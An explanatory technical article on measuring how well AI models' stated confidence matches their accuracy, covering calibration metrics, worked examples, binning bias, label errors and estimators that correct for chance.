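# Measuring AI calibration when the labels saying which answers are correct contain errors

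## What does it mean for an AI model's confidence to be calibrated, and how is it measured?

Calibration is how closely a predictor's stated probabilities match how often its predictions come true. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Likewise, when a calibrated AI model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Confidence here means the probability that the model, or a method attached to it, assigns to an answer being correct.

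In symbols, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p that it uses,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

where the vertical bar means "given that". The condition describes a whole population of answers. A single answer is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 in it always misses, by 0.3 or by 0.7. Only across many answers at 0.7 can the share of correct ones come out at 70%.

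People and programs use a model's confidence to decide which answers to act on and which to check. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out that two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one of them has low confidence when it is wrong. They also checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results, although the GPT-4 report had included one. They present this as an illustration, not a full survey.

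Calibration is different from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are correct. A model that is right 95% of the time but always gives a confidence of 0.6 is accurate and badly calibrated. Calibration is also different from ranking, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30% that are wrong. A model can also rank answers perfectly and be badly calibrated, for example if it gives each right answer 0.99 and each wrong answer 0.98 when half of its answers are wrong.

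### From a question to a correctness label

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Middlemarch*?" in its own words with "Mary Ann Evans", and the evaluator obtains a confidence of 0.9 for that answer. A grader compares it with the reference answer, which is the answer the benchmark lists as correct, in this case "George Eliot". The grader then records a correctness label, 1 for correct or 0 for wrong. The grader may be a string-matching rule, a trained model, an AI judge or a person. After many questions, the evaluator has a list of confidence-label pairs and uses a formula to turn the list into one summary number.

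George Eliot was the pen name of Mary Ann Evans, so the answer is correct, but a string-matching rule would still record a 0. The calculation would then include a confident error that the model never made, and no one could tell from the pair (0.9, 0) alone that the label is wrong.

Evaluators can obtain a model's confidence in several ways. Token confidence is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Their product is the probability of the whole answer. Because this product shrinks as answers get longer, evaluators often take its T-th root, where T is the number of tokens. *BaseCal* (2026) describes aggregated token probability as the common baseline for free-form question answering. Verbalized confidence is what the model states when asked how sure it is. Other methods measure how well several sampled answers agree, or train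 a small classifier on the model's internal activations.

These methods can give very different results for the same answers. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test with ten options, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Google's small Gemma-3-4B model was right 15.7% of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.497 for its token confidence and 0.783 for its verbalized confidence. On easier benchmarks the two methods usually differed little, and the gap was sometimes smaller for verbalized confidence.

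A model's stated confidence also depends on how it is asked. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice to answer or pass. The rank correlations between formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. Of 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 were 90 or higher, but the model chose to pass in 26.8% of those cases when a wrong answer carried a penalty. Larger models may be more consistent, but a calibration score always applies to both a model and the method used to get its confidence.

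A model's confidence can refer to the chance that a particular answer is correct or the chance that the model would solve the question if sampled again, a distinction Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) draw in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. A model that succeeds on half its attempts at a question has a 0.5 chance of solving it, but each finished answer is either right or wrong. Most calibration scores, and the formulas below, concern confidence in a particular answer.

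The well-known benchmark *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) follows the whole procedure. It has 2,500 expert-written questions, about a quarter of them multiple choice and the rest with short exact answers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues prompted each model for an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. An AI judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, then extracted the final answer and returned "yes" or "no" depending on whether it matched the reference answer. They instructed the judge not to try solving the problem, and to enter a confidence of 100% if the response contained none.

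GPT-4o got 2.7% of the questions right, with a calibration error of 89%. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest error, at 73%. Errors this large are possible only if the models gave most answers with very high confidence. However, the organizers had kept only questions that leading models of the time failed, which makes any model look more overconfident than it would on an ordinary mix of questions.

### The formulas

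Write C for the confidence of a randomly chosen answer. **Expected calibration error** (ECE) is the average absolute gap between confidence and the true share of correct answers at that confidence:

ECE = E[ |P(correct | C) − C| ]

where E means the average over all answers. Nobody observes P(correct | C) directly, and a finite test may contain only one answer at a given confidence. The usual estimate, **binned ECE**, therefore groups answers with similar confidence into bins. If bin b holds n(b) of the N answers, acc(b) is the share of them labeled correct, and conf(b) is their mean confidence, then

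binned ECE = Σ (n(b)/N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

with the sum running over the bins. **RMS calibration error**, the number that Humanity's Last Exam reports, squares the gaps before averaging and takes the root at the end:

RMS calibration error = √( Σ (n(b)/N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))² )

RMS calibration error gives more weight than binned ECE to large gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it is never smaller than ECE on the same bins. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, catalogs 82 measures and treats these two as members of one family, with exponent 1 for ECE and 2 for RMS calibration error. Many evaluators use 10 or 15 bins of equal width, while *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, sorts predictions by confidence and puts 100 in each bin.

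The **Brier score**, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 for weather forecasts, needs no bins. With c for the confidence in an answer and y for its correctness label,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (c − y)²

summed over answers, with lower scores better. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a predictor gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty for stating c is 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is smallest at c = 0.7.

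The Brier score measures both calibration and how well a model's confidence levels separate right answers from wrong ones. As *AugMix* explains, it equals the square of the RMS calibration error plus the average of P(1 − P), where P is the share of correct answers at each confidence level. The second term is small when the answers at each confidence level are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) scored the verbalized confidence of 15 frontier models and reports that the most accurate was not the best calibrated. It used the Brier score, so its ranking reflects how well each model separates right answers from wrong ones as well as its calibration.

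**AUROC** measures ranking alone. It is the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

where C⁺ is the confidence of the correct answer and C⁻ that of the wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. Lowering every confidence by 0.1 leaves AUROC unchanged, because the order stays the same.

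### Ten answers worked through

The following ten answers are invented. For the moment, assume that every label is right.

| Answer | Confidence | Correctness label | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
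| 10 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |

The model is right six times out of ten, and its mean confidence is 0.7.

*ECE.* Suppose these ten are all the answers the model will ever give, so the shares in the table are the true ones. At confidence 0.9 the share correct is 0.75, a gap of 0.15. At 0.8 it is 1.0 (gap 0.20), at 0.6 it is 0.5 (gap 0.10), and at 0.3 it is 0 (gap 0.30). The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the fraction of answers at each confidence, which is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.18.

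Binned ECE groups answers by confidence, here into two bins split at 0.5. The lower bin holds answers 9 and 10 and has a gap of 0.30. The upper bin holds the other eight, with a mean confidence of 0.8. Six of these are correct, a share of 0.75, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. This is lower than 0.18 because underconfidence at 0.8 offsets overconfidence at 0.9 and 0.6 within the upper bin.

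*RMS calibration error.* The same two bins give √(0.2 × 0.30² + 0.8 × 0.05²) = √0.02, or about 0.14.

*Brier score.* The last column sums to 1.62, so the score is 0.162.

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers against confidence, with a diagonal line marking perfect calibration. Points below the line mean overconfidence, and points above it mean underconfidence. Lane recommends placing each point at the mean confidence of its bin because the bin's midpoint can mislead. With two bins, the diagram has points at (0.3, 0) and (0.8, 0.75). Both are below the line, so the model looks mildly overconfident in the upper bin and badly overconfident in the lower one. Plotting the four confidence values separately puts the point for 0.8 well above the line.

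Replacing every confidence in the table with the model's accuracy, 0.6, reduces ECE, binned ECE and RMS calibration error to zero. The Brier score worsens from 0.162 to 0.24, and AUROC falls from 0.79 to 0.5. Anyone choosing by ECE would pick the constant confidences, even though they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

In real data, confidence scores can have a lower ECE yet be worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared verbalized confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers. Verbalized confidence had the lower binned ECE (0.037 versus 0.070) but the worse Brier score (0.171 versus 0.147). It clustered near the models' average accuracy of 28% and, by their measure, separated right from wrong answers about half as well. Training can produce the same pattern. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for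 Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Wang, Luo and colleagues rewarded the open model Qwen3-8B for calibrated confidence. Its ECE fell, but its AUROC did not improve. The training had mostly shifted answers among a few frequently used confidence values. For this reason, *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on calibrating reasoning models, reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE, and readers should want all three.

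### Why free-form answers are harder to label

In a multiple-choice test, the grader only has to check whether the model picked the option marked correct. Confidence is also easier to define, because the evaluator can divide the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) took this approach in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, an early study that found the language models T5, BART and GPT-2 poorly calibrated. They used multiple-choice questions and questions whose answer is a span of a given passage. They considered free-form datasets but left them out because they found it hard to grade answers that could be correct paraphrases.

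Paraphrase also affects token confidence. In one example, the model gave a probability of 0.04 to "devoted", the correct description of a character, and 0.94 to "dedicated". A low token confidence may therefore reflect an unusual choice of word rather than doubt about the substance.

AI judges have since made free-form answers easier to grade, and researchers now report calibration scores for much longer outputs. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) applies RMS calibration error to 398 proof tasks in theoretical computer science, counting a proof as correct if a verifier accepts it. The formula is the same as for multiple choice, but the grader does more work to produce each 0 or 1, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense still list the definition of correctness for open-ended text as an unsolved problem. Short answers can also be misgraded. When Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades, they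 disagreed with five, all of them correct mathematical answers that the grader had rejected over formatting.

A computed calibration score can therefore differ from the model's true calibration error for three reasons.

- **Too few answers per bin.** Chance alone can move a bin's share of correct answers. The lower bin in the example holds two answers, and one lucky guess would have raised its share from 0 to 0.5. Wider bins hold more answers but let opposite errors cancel, as the upper bin did.
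- **Wrong labels.** The grader may misjudge an answer, or the reference answer may itself be mistaken. If answer 4 in the table was really "Mary Ann Evans", correcting its label would turn the upper bin from overconfident to underconfident.
- **Questions without a single right answer.** Some questions have several correct answers, the case that *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) takes up. A model that knows four of them may spread its token probability so that each gets about 0.25, although every one is correct. On other questions informed people disagree, and even for Humanity's Last Exam, which admits only questions with one definite answer, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed on 15.4% of the public set.

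## How far can the choice of bins distort the score when every label is right?

Even with perfect labels, binned ECE is usually higher or lower than the true ECE. Bins with few answers raise the score because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy count as miscalibration, while wide bins lower it because overconfidence and underconfidence in the same bin cancel. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) calls the error from having a finite sample statistical bias and the error from grouping answers binning bias.

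### Chance gaps raise the score

Take a perfectly calibrated model and a bin of n answers, all with confidence p. Each answer is correct with probability p, so the share of correct answers in the bin has mean p and standard deviation

σ = √( p(1 − p)/n )

In any one test the share lands somewhat above or below p. Signed gaps would tend to cancel across many bins, but ECE averages absolute values, so they accumulate. Unless the bin is very small, the share roughly follows a normal distribution, and a normal variable is on average √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations from its mean. The expected gap is therefore

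E|share correct − p| ≈ √( 2p(1 − p)/(πn) )

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers with confidences all very close to 0.8, and each has an 80% chance of being correct. An evaluator sorts them by confidence and cuts the list into bins of equal size. The true ECE is zero, but the expected score depends on the number of bins:

| Bins | Answers per bin | Expected binned ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
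| 10 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.32 |

Suppose a model gives every answer 80% confidence and 80% of its answers are correct. With one answer per bin, the gap is 0.2 for each correct answer and 0.8 for each wrong one, which averages to 0.32. In general, the chance error grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it with the same number of bins takes four times as many answers.

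Squared gaps have the same problem. Chatterjee and Barber (2026) prove in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* that with K bins and N answers, chance changes the expected average squared gap by at most K/N. For a calibrated model whose confidences spread evenly from 0 to 1, the increase is about K/(6N), where 1/6 is the average of p(1 − p) over that range. With ten bins and 1,000 answers, the increase is about 0.0017, and its square root gives an RMS calibration error of about 0.04.

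### Opposite gaps cancel inside a bin

Suppose that half of the answers in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9 have confidence 0.82 and half have confidence 0.88. The model is right on 92% of the answers at 0.82 and on 78% of those at 0.88. It is underconfident by 0.10 on one half and overconfident by 0.10 on the other, so the true ECE for these answers is 0.10. But the bin's mean confidence and its share of correct answers are both 0.85, so its gap is zero. Collecting more answers doesn't fix this, but splitting the bin at 0.85 recovers the full 0.10.

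Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, prove that with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but never raise it. They also show that for any set of bins, there is a case in which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. On 25,000 ImageNet photographs, they measured an RMS calibration error of about 0.02 for an image classifier with 15 bins, and at least twice that with finer bins. They attribute the difference to overconfidence and underconfidence cancelling out within the wider bins. However, chance gaps between confidence and accuracy also grow with the number of bins. With 100 bins and 25,000 images, even a perfectly calibrated model could score up to about 0.03 unless the estimator subtracts the error expected by chance.

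Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works through a case where both errors matter. The forecasts are of continuous quantities rather than right or wrong answers, but binning has the same effect. The miscalibration alternates in direction, completing 50 cycles across the range, and its true size is 0.127. With 50 equal bins, each bin holds one whole cycle, so the miscalibration cancels out. With 100 bins, about 0.08 of the 0.127 shows up. For a sample of 5,000, Kipnis calculates that a test can use at most 303 bins before chance pushes the sum of its false-alarm and miss rates above 10%.

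Such rapid swings are contrived. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, nothing cancels, and with enough data even a single bin gives the true ECE. Cancellation matters when a model is overconfident in one range and underconfident in another, a common result of recalibration (adjusting a model's confidences using labeled answers).

No test can fully rule out hidden cancellation when confidence varies continuously. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that adding √(2 ln(1/δ)/N) to the measured score gives an upper limit on the binned ECE that holds with probability 1 − δ, if the bins were fixed in advance. For 1,000 answers and 95% certainty, this adds about 0.08. The true ECE has no useful limit of this kind, because accuracy could rise and fall between the confidence values in the sample.

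### Simulations in which the true error is known

The true calibration error of a real model is unknown, so Roelofs, Cain and colleagues built artificial models in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020). They started from the outputs of ten image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each classifier, they fitted one curve to the distribution of its confidences and another to its accuracy at each confidence level. The two curves define an artificial model whose RMS calibration error the researchers could calculate directly.

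They then drew a sample of confidences from the first curve and gave each a label of 1 with the probability set by the second. They computed a binned score for the sample, repeated this 1,000 times, and subtracted the true error from the average score to get the bias. The artificial models only approximate the real classifiers, with average binned errors that differed from the real ones by 0.7 to 3.4 percentage points.

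The binned score was sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The number of bins that gave the smallest bias grew with the sample size. But evaluators can't look up the best number, because it also depends on the distribution of confidences and on the unknown accuracy curve.

**Equal-mass bins**, which each hold the same number of answers, had less bias throughout than **equal-width bins**, which divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of the same length. The classifiers gave most answers a confidence near 1, so equal-width bins put most of the sample into the top bin, where opposite gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel, and spread a few answers over the rest. With 15 equal-width bins, the bias on the CIFAR models even grew with sample size. Roelofs and colleagues suggest that larger samples are more likely to put a few answers into bins that would otherwise be empty, and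 that these bins give poor estimates.

The monotonic sweep method uses the data to set the number of bins. It assumes that a model's true accuracy never falls as its confidence rises, so any fall from one bin to the next must be due to chance. The evaluator starts with two bins and adds one at a time until the share of correct answers drops between neighboring bins, then uses the last number of bins that produced no drop. Suppose the shares are 0.60 and 0.80 with two bins, 0.50, 0.71 and 0.89 with three, and 0.48, 0.72, 0.69 and 0.91 with four. The evaluator uses three bins, because with four the share drops from 0.72 to 0.69.

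With equal-mass bins, the sweep had a mean absolute bias of 0.35 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for a 15-bin estimator that subtracts the expected chance error. Its advantage was clearest in small samples. It worked less well for perfectly calibrated models because it used too many bins, when four or fewer would have been best. Roelofs and colleagues advise against using it with equal-width bins.

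The sweep also depends heavily on its assumption that accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. In the example with confidences of 0.82 and 0.88, accuracy really does fall, from 92% to 78%. The sweep would treat the fall as chance, go back to a single bin and report an error of zero. Roelofs and colleagues defended the assumption for classifiers trained in the standard way, but tested it only on image classifiers. The assumption is less safe when a language model states its confidence in words or numbers.

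Simpler rules for choosing the number of bins can also distort the score. Chatterjee and Barber tested four classifiers that label product reviews as positive or negative, comparing scores from samples of 100 to 10,000 reviews with an estimate from 50,000. Ten bins worked well for two of the classifiers but gave inconsistent results for the other two. Setting the number of bins to the cube root of the sample size still left noticeable errors for two classifiers, while the square root came closer to the 50,000-review estimate as the sample grew. Using one bin for every 20 reviews gave scores that were too high at every sample size, as the formula for chance gaps predicts, because a larger sample doesn't put more answers in the average bin.

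### Well-calibrated models suffer most

Chance adds less to a large gap than to a small one. If a bin's true gap is zero, chance can only increase the measured gap. If the true gap is large, chance increases it about as often as it reduces it, and the two nearly balance. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives the expected measured gap for a bin with true gap μ and standard deviation σ:

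E|measured gap| = σ√(2/π) × exp(−μ²/(2σ²)) + μ × [1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)]

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For bins of 100 answers with σ = 0.04, as in the earlier example, the formula gives:

| True gap | Expected measured gap | Excess |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| 0.02 | 0.036 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.004 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | less than 0.001 |

Simulations by Roelofs and colleagues show the same pattern. A measured RMS calibration error of 20% is probably close to the truth, but a perfectly calibrated model can score 2% even with 5,000 answers. The K/(6N) formula gives a similar result. With 15 bins and 5,000 answers it equals 0.0005, and the square root of that is 0.022. At a 5% false-alarm rate, detecting a true error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500 answers, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Many language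 model benchmarks have fewer than 10,000 questions, so small calibration errors on them are hard to distinguish from zero.

The bias can also misrank models tested on samples of different sizes. Suppose model A is overconfident by 0.02 throughout and model B by 0.05, and both give confidences near 0.8. An evaluator tests A on 200 answers and B on 10,000, using ten equal-mass bins for each. The expected scores are about 0.073 for A and 0.050 for B, so the better calibrated model gets the worse score. On 10,000 answers, A would score about 0.02.

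Using the same sample size removes this problem, but the bias also depends on how a model's confidences are distributed. Roelofs and colleagues found that at 200 answers, a measured error of 12% could correspond to a true error of 5% or 8%, depending on that distribution. Recalibration changes the distribution, so it also changes the bias. When Roelofs and colleagues compared three recalibration methods on the ten real classifiers, the best method for three of the classifiers was different with 15 equal-width bins than with the monotonic sweep.

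Whether the choice of bins changes a conclusion depends largely on how far apart the scores are. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares a model's published confidences with two recalibrated versions on about a thousand items. Going from 5 to 20 equal-width bins raised the calibration error of the published confidences by 17%, from 0.133 to 0.156, and that of the best recalibrated version by 38%, from 0.065 to 0.090. The smaller error grew proportionally more, as expected when chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to the score, but the three versions ranked in the same order under all five binning rules tested.

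The differences between methods in the study by Ghosh and colleagues are less certain. With 15 bins, verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and a classifier applied to the model's internal activations had 0.050. With 10 bins the scores were nearly equal, at 0.033 and 0.034. Chance could explain most of either score. A perfectly calibrated method would have an expected ECE of about 0.028 if it spread the 842 answers evenly over five bins, with confidences near the models' average accuracy of 28%.

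Two calibration measures can also rank methods in opposite orders. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized confidence with the probability that a model assigns to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. For Llama-3.1-8B's answers to MMLU questions, verbalized confidence had the lower ECE (0.160 versus 0.219) but the higher RMS calibration error (0.281 versus 0.253). The RMS measure used bins that adapt to the data and also gives large gaps more weight, so either difference could have caused the reversal. The bins clearly mattered in another test, on writing database queries, where the "yes" probability for Qwen2.5-7B had an RMS calibration error of 0.295 and an ECE of 0.339. The RMS error can't be lower than the ECE if both use the same bins.

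### Confidences that pile up on round numbers

Verbalized confidence behaves differently from token confidence because models use only a few values. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) asked six language models to state their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100 on three benchmarks. The models used only 15 to 28 different numbers, and each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. That one value contributes about 0.14 (0.68 × 0.21) to the model's ECE of 0.15.

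Equal-width bins divide these values unevenly. Most bins are empty or nearly so, while the top one may hold both 0.95 and 1.00, so overconfidence at one value can cancel underconfidence at the other. Small changes to the bins also move large groups of answers. With ten bins, 0.90 falls exactly on an edge, and whether it is grouped with 0.85 or 0.95 depends on how the software assigns edge values. With 15 bins, the nearest edges are at 0.867 and 0.933, so 0.90 is separated from both. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang report an ECE of 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. They describe the change from 10 to 20 bins as about 13%, but an increase from 0.082 to 0.102 is about 24%.

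Equal-mass bins may instead have to split answers that share a value. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of questions. With ten equal-mass bins, that value fills about four, and something arbitrary, such as the order of the file, determines which answers go in each. Suppose 420 answers have a confidence of 0.95 and the model is perfectly calibrated at that value. Splitting them across four bins raises the expected gap from about 0.008 to 0.017 without adding detail. If the file lists easy subjects before hard ones, the split also creates gaps unrelated to confidence.

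At the other end of the scale, equal-mass bins merge many rarely used values, whose gaps may cancel. On the same answers, GPT-5.2's ECE was 0.051 with ten equal-mass bins and 0.082 with ten equal-width bins. For Llama 4 Maverick, the scores were 0.078 and 0.115. Neither type of bin can reliably check the other here, because each groups the values arbitrarily.

Grouping answers by their exact stated confidence avoids both problems, because errors in calibration at 0.90 and 0.95 can't cancel and all answers at 0.95 stay in one group. It also makes the true ECE measurable, as Kumar and colleagues point out for any model that uses a limited set of confidence values. Only chance error remains, and it is small for values that the model uses often.

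Giving each rare confidence value its own bin can inflate the ECE. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers share three values near 0.9, with 300 answers each, and the other 100 are spread over 20 values near 0.6, with five answers each. If the model is perfectly calibrated and each value has its own bin, the 900 common answers add about 0.012 to the expected ECE and the 100 rare ones add about 0.017. Merging the rare values into two bins of 50 answers reduces their contribution to about 0.006. A sensible rule is therefore to give each frequent value its own bin and merge neighboring rare values, choosing the bins without looking at the labels. This rule doesn't help with token confidence, because almost every answer has its own value and a separate bin for each value would hold only one answer.

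## Which estimators and diagrams reduce the errors caused by binning?

Several estimators remove part of the error that chance adds to binned ECE, and some use no bins. None fully removes both the gaps that arise by chance and the cancellation of opposite gaps, because reducing one tends to increase the other.

Kängsepp, Valk and Kull (2022), in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View*, treat calibration measurement as curve fitting. An evaluator uses the test labels to fit a curve that estimates the share of correct answers at each confidence level, then measures how far the curve is from the diagonal. A flexible curve follows chance variation in the labels, while a rigid one can miss real changes in accuracy. They prove that binned ECE is a special case where the fitted curve consists of one line segment per bin, each parallel to the diagonal.

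### Subtracting the error expected by chance

Chance adds a predictable amount to a bin's squared gap, so an evaluator can subtract it. For a bin of n answers with mean confidence conf and share correct acc, the corrected squared gap is

(acc − conf)² − acc(1 − acc)/(n − 1)

The second term estimates the variance of acc, which is the average amount that chance adds. The evaluator then averages the corrected gaps, weighted by bin size, and takes the square root to get an RMS calibration error. Kumar and colleagues took this correction from weather forecasting research.

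Suppose a bin holds 50 answers with a mean confidence of 0.80, and 36 of them (0.72) are correct. The gap is 0.08, and its square is 0.0064. Subtracting the correction, 0.72 × 0.28/49 or about 0.0041, leaves 0.0023. The square root of that is 0.048, so chance could account for much of the original 0.08 gap.

If 38 of the 50 answers were correct, the squared gap would be 0.0016 and the correction 0.0037, giving an estimate of −0.0021. A true squared gap can't be negative, but the evaluator should still include this value in the sum. Replacing negative values with zero bin by bin would bring back the upward bias, so only a negative total should be set to zero.

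The correction helps most when bins hold few answers. Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of answers needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins without the correction, but only in proportion to the square root of that number with the correction. Going from 25 bins to 100 therefore takes about four times as many answers without the correction and twice as many with it. They drew 1,000 samples from 7,000 CIFAR-10 images and compared the estimates with the error on the full set. With 100 bins, the corrected estimates were much closer. With 10 bins, the results were mixed, although the correction avoided the worst estimates.

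ECE uses absolute gaps, which have no exact bias correction. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and is right with probability θ. The expected value of any estimate based on n labels is a polynomial in θ of degree at most n. The squared error, (θ − 0.5)², is a polynomial of degree 2, so two labels are enough to estimate it without bias. The absolute error, |θ − 0.5|, isn't a polynomial because it has a sharp corner at 0.5, so it can't be estimated without bias from any number of labels.

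Kumar and colleagues therefore estimate the bias by simulation. They treat each bin's measured share of correct answers as the true one and draw many new shares from a normal distribution with that share as its mean and acc(1 − acc)/n as its variance. The average simulated gap is larger than the measured gap, and they subtract the difference. In the bin with 36 correct answers out of 50, the standard deviation is 0.063 and the average simulated gap is 0.086. Subtracting the estimated bias of 0.006 reduces the gap from 0.080 to 0.074.

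This correction is too small for well-calibrated models because the simulation starts from the measured gap, which chance has already enlarged, instead of the true gap. If the true gap is zero in every bin, the correction removes only about 41% of the chance error on average (√2 − 1, under the normal approximation). For 1,000 answers with confidences near 0.8 in ten equal bins, it lowers the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model from about 0.032 to 0.019. Kumar and colleagues call the method a heuristic, but in their tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, its estimates were much closer to the full dataset's binned ECE than uncorrected ECE was.

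Both corrections estimate the binned error more accurately, but they can't detect miscalibration that cancels out within a bin. They help with that only indirectly, by making narrower bins practical.

### A confidence interval for the squared error

To show how much a score could change with another sample of questions, many researchers add error bars with the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the test answers with replacement and recomputes the score each time. Sun, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) found in *A Confidence Interval for the ℓ2 Expected Calibration Error* that bootstrap intervals contain the true squared calibration error less often than they should, especially when that error is small.

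The confidence interval is hard to build because the corrected squared error varies differently for calibrated and miscalibrated models. With n answers and m bins, its chance variation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a miscalibrated model, but faster, roughly in proportion to √m/n, for a perfectly calibrated one. Sun and colleagues therefore build the interval in two steps. They first take the corrected estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error, and adjust the lower end because the true error can't be negative. They then decide separately whether to include zero, by checking if the estimate is below a threshold that a calibrated model's estimate would rarely exceed.

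For 1,000 answers with confidences near 0.8 in ten equally filled bins, this threshold is about 0.0012 under a normal approximation. That corresponds to an RMS calibration error of about 0.034, so the test couldn't distinguish a smaller measured error from zero.

Sun and colleagues suggest that if the interval touches zero, a model's provider can argue that the test data don't distinguish it from a calibrated model. A small test can easily produce such an interval. The upper end is more informative, because it shows how large an error is consistent with the data. The method assumes a large sample and an accuracy that changes smoothly with confidence. Under those conditions, it gave shorter intervals than the general-purpose alternatives of subsampling and a sample-splitting method called HulC.

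### Smoothing instead of binning

ECE can jump when confidences barely change. Suppose a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and half of them are correct, so its ECE is zero. If the confidences of the correct answers move to 0.501 and those of the wrong answers to 0.499, the ECE becomes 0.499, because every answer at 0.501 is correct and every answer at 0.499 is wrong. Binned ECE makes the same jump if a bin edge lies at 0.5.

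Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, avoid such jumps by replacing bins with a bell-shaped weighting. Each answer contributes the difference between its correctness label y and its confidence c. The method spreads this difference over nearby confidence values, adds up the contributions at each point t, and integrates the absolute total:

smooth ECE(σ) = ∫ | (1/N) Σ K(t, c)(y − c) | dt

where the sum runs over the N answers, and K is a bell curve of width σ centered on c and folded back at 0 and 1 to stay inside the range. Opposite gaps much closer together than σ cancel, much as they do in a bin.

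The evaluator doesn't have to choose the bell curve's width, σ. Widening the curve never raises the result, so the result equals σ at exactly one width, and Błasiok and Nakkiran report that value. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, it is about 0.02 instead of 0.499.

They also prove that smooth ECE lies between d/2 and 2√d, where d is another measure of miscalibration, the smallest average change in confidences that would make the model perfectly calibrated. This range is wide, running from 0.005 to 0.2 when d is 0.01.

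Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend bins over smoothing when a predictor uses only a few values, as in a set of Finnish rain forecasts given in multiples of 10%. The same reasoning applies to verbalized confidence, where smoothing would blend answers at 0.90 with those at 0.95 for no benefit. For continuous confidences, the jumps may matter little in practice. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram et al., 2024) compared binned ECE with another smoothed version on image classifiers and found that the two tracked each other closely.

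### Predicting only the sign of the gap

Berta and colleagues' V-ECE estimator uses the fact that the absolute gap at a given confidence equals the average of y − c if the model is underconfident there, and the average of c − y if it is overconfident. An evaluator who knows the direction of the gap at each confidence can therefore calculate ECE without first estimating the gap's size.

To find the direction, V-ECE divides the test answers into five parts, fits a recalibration function to four of them, and applies it to the fifth. An answer contributes y − c if the function raises its confidence and c − y if the function lowers it. The method repeats this for each part and averages the contributions over all answers.

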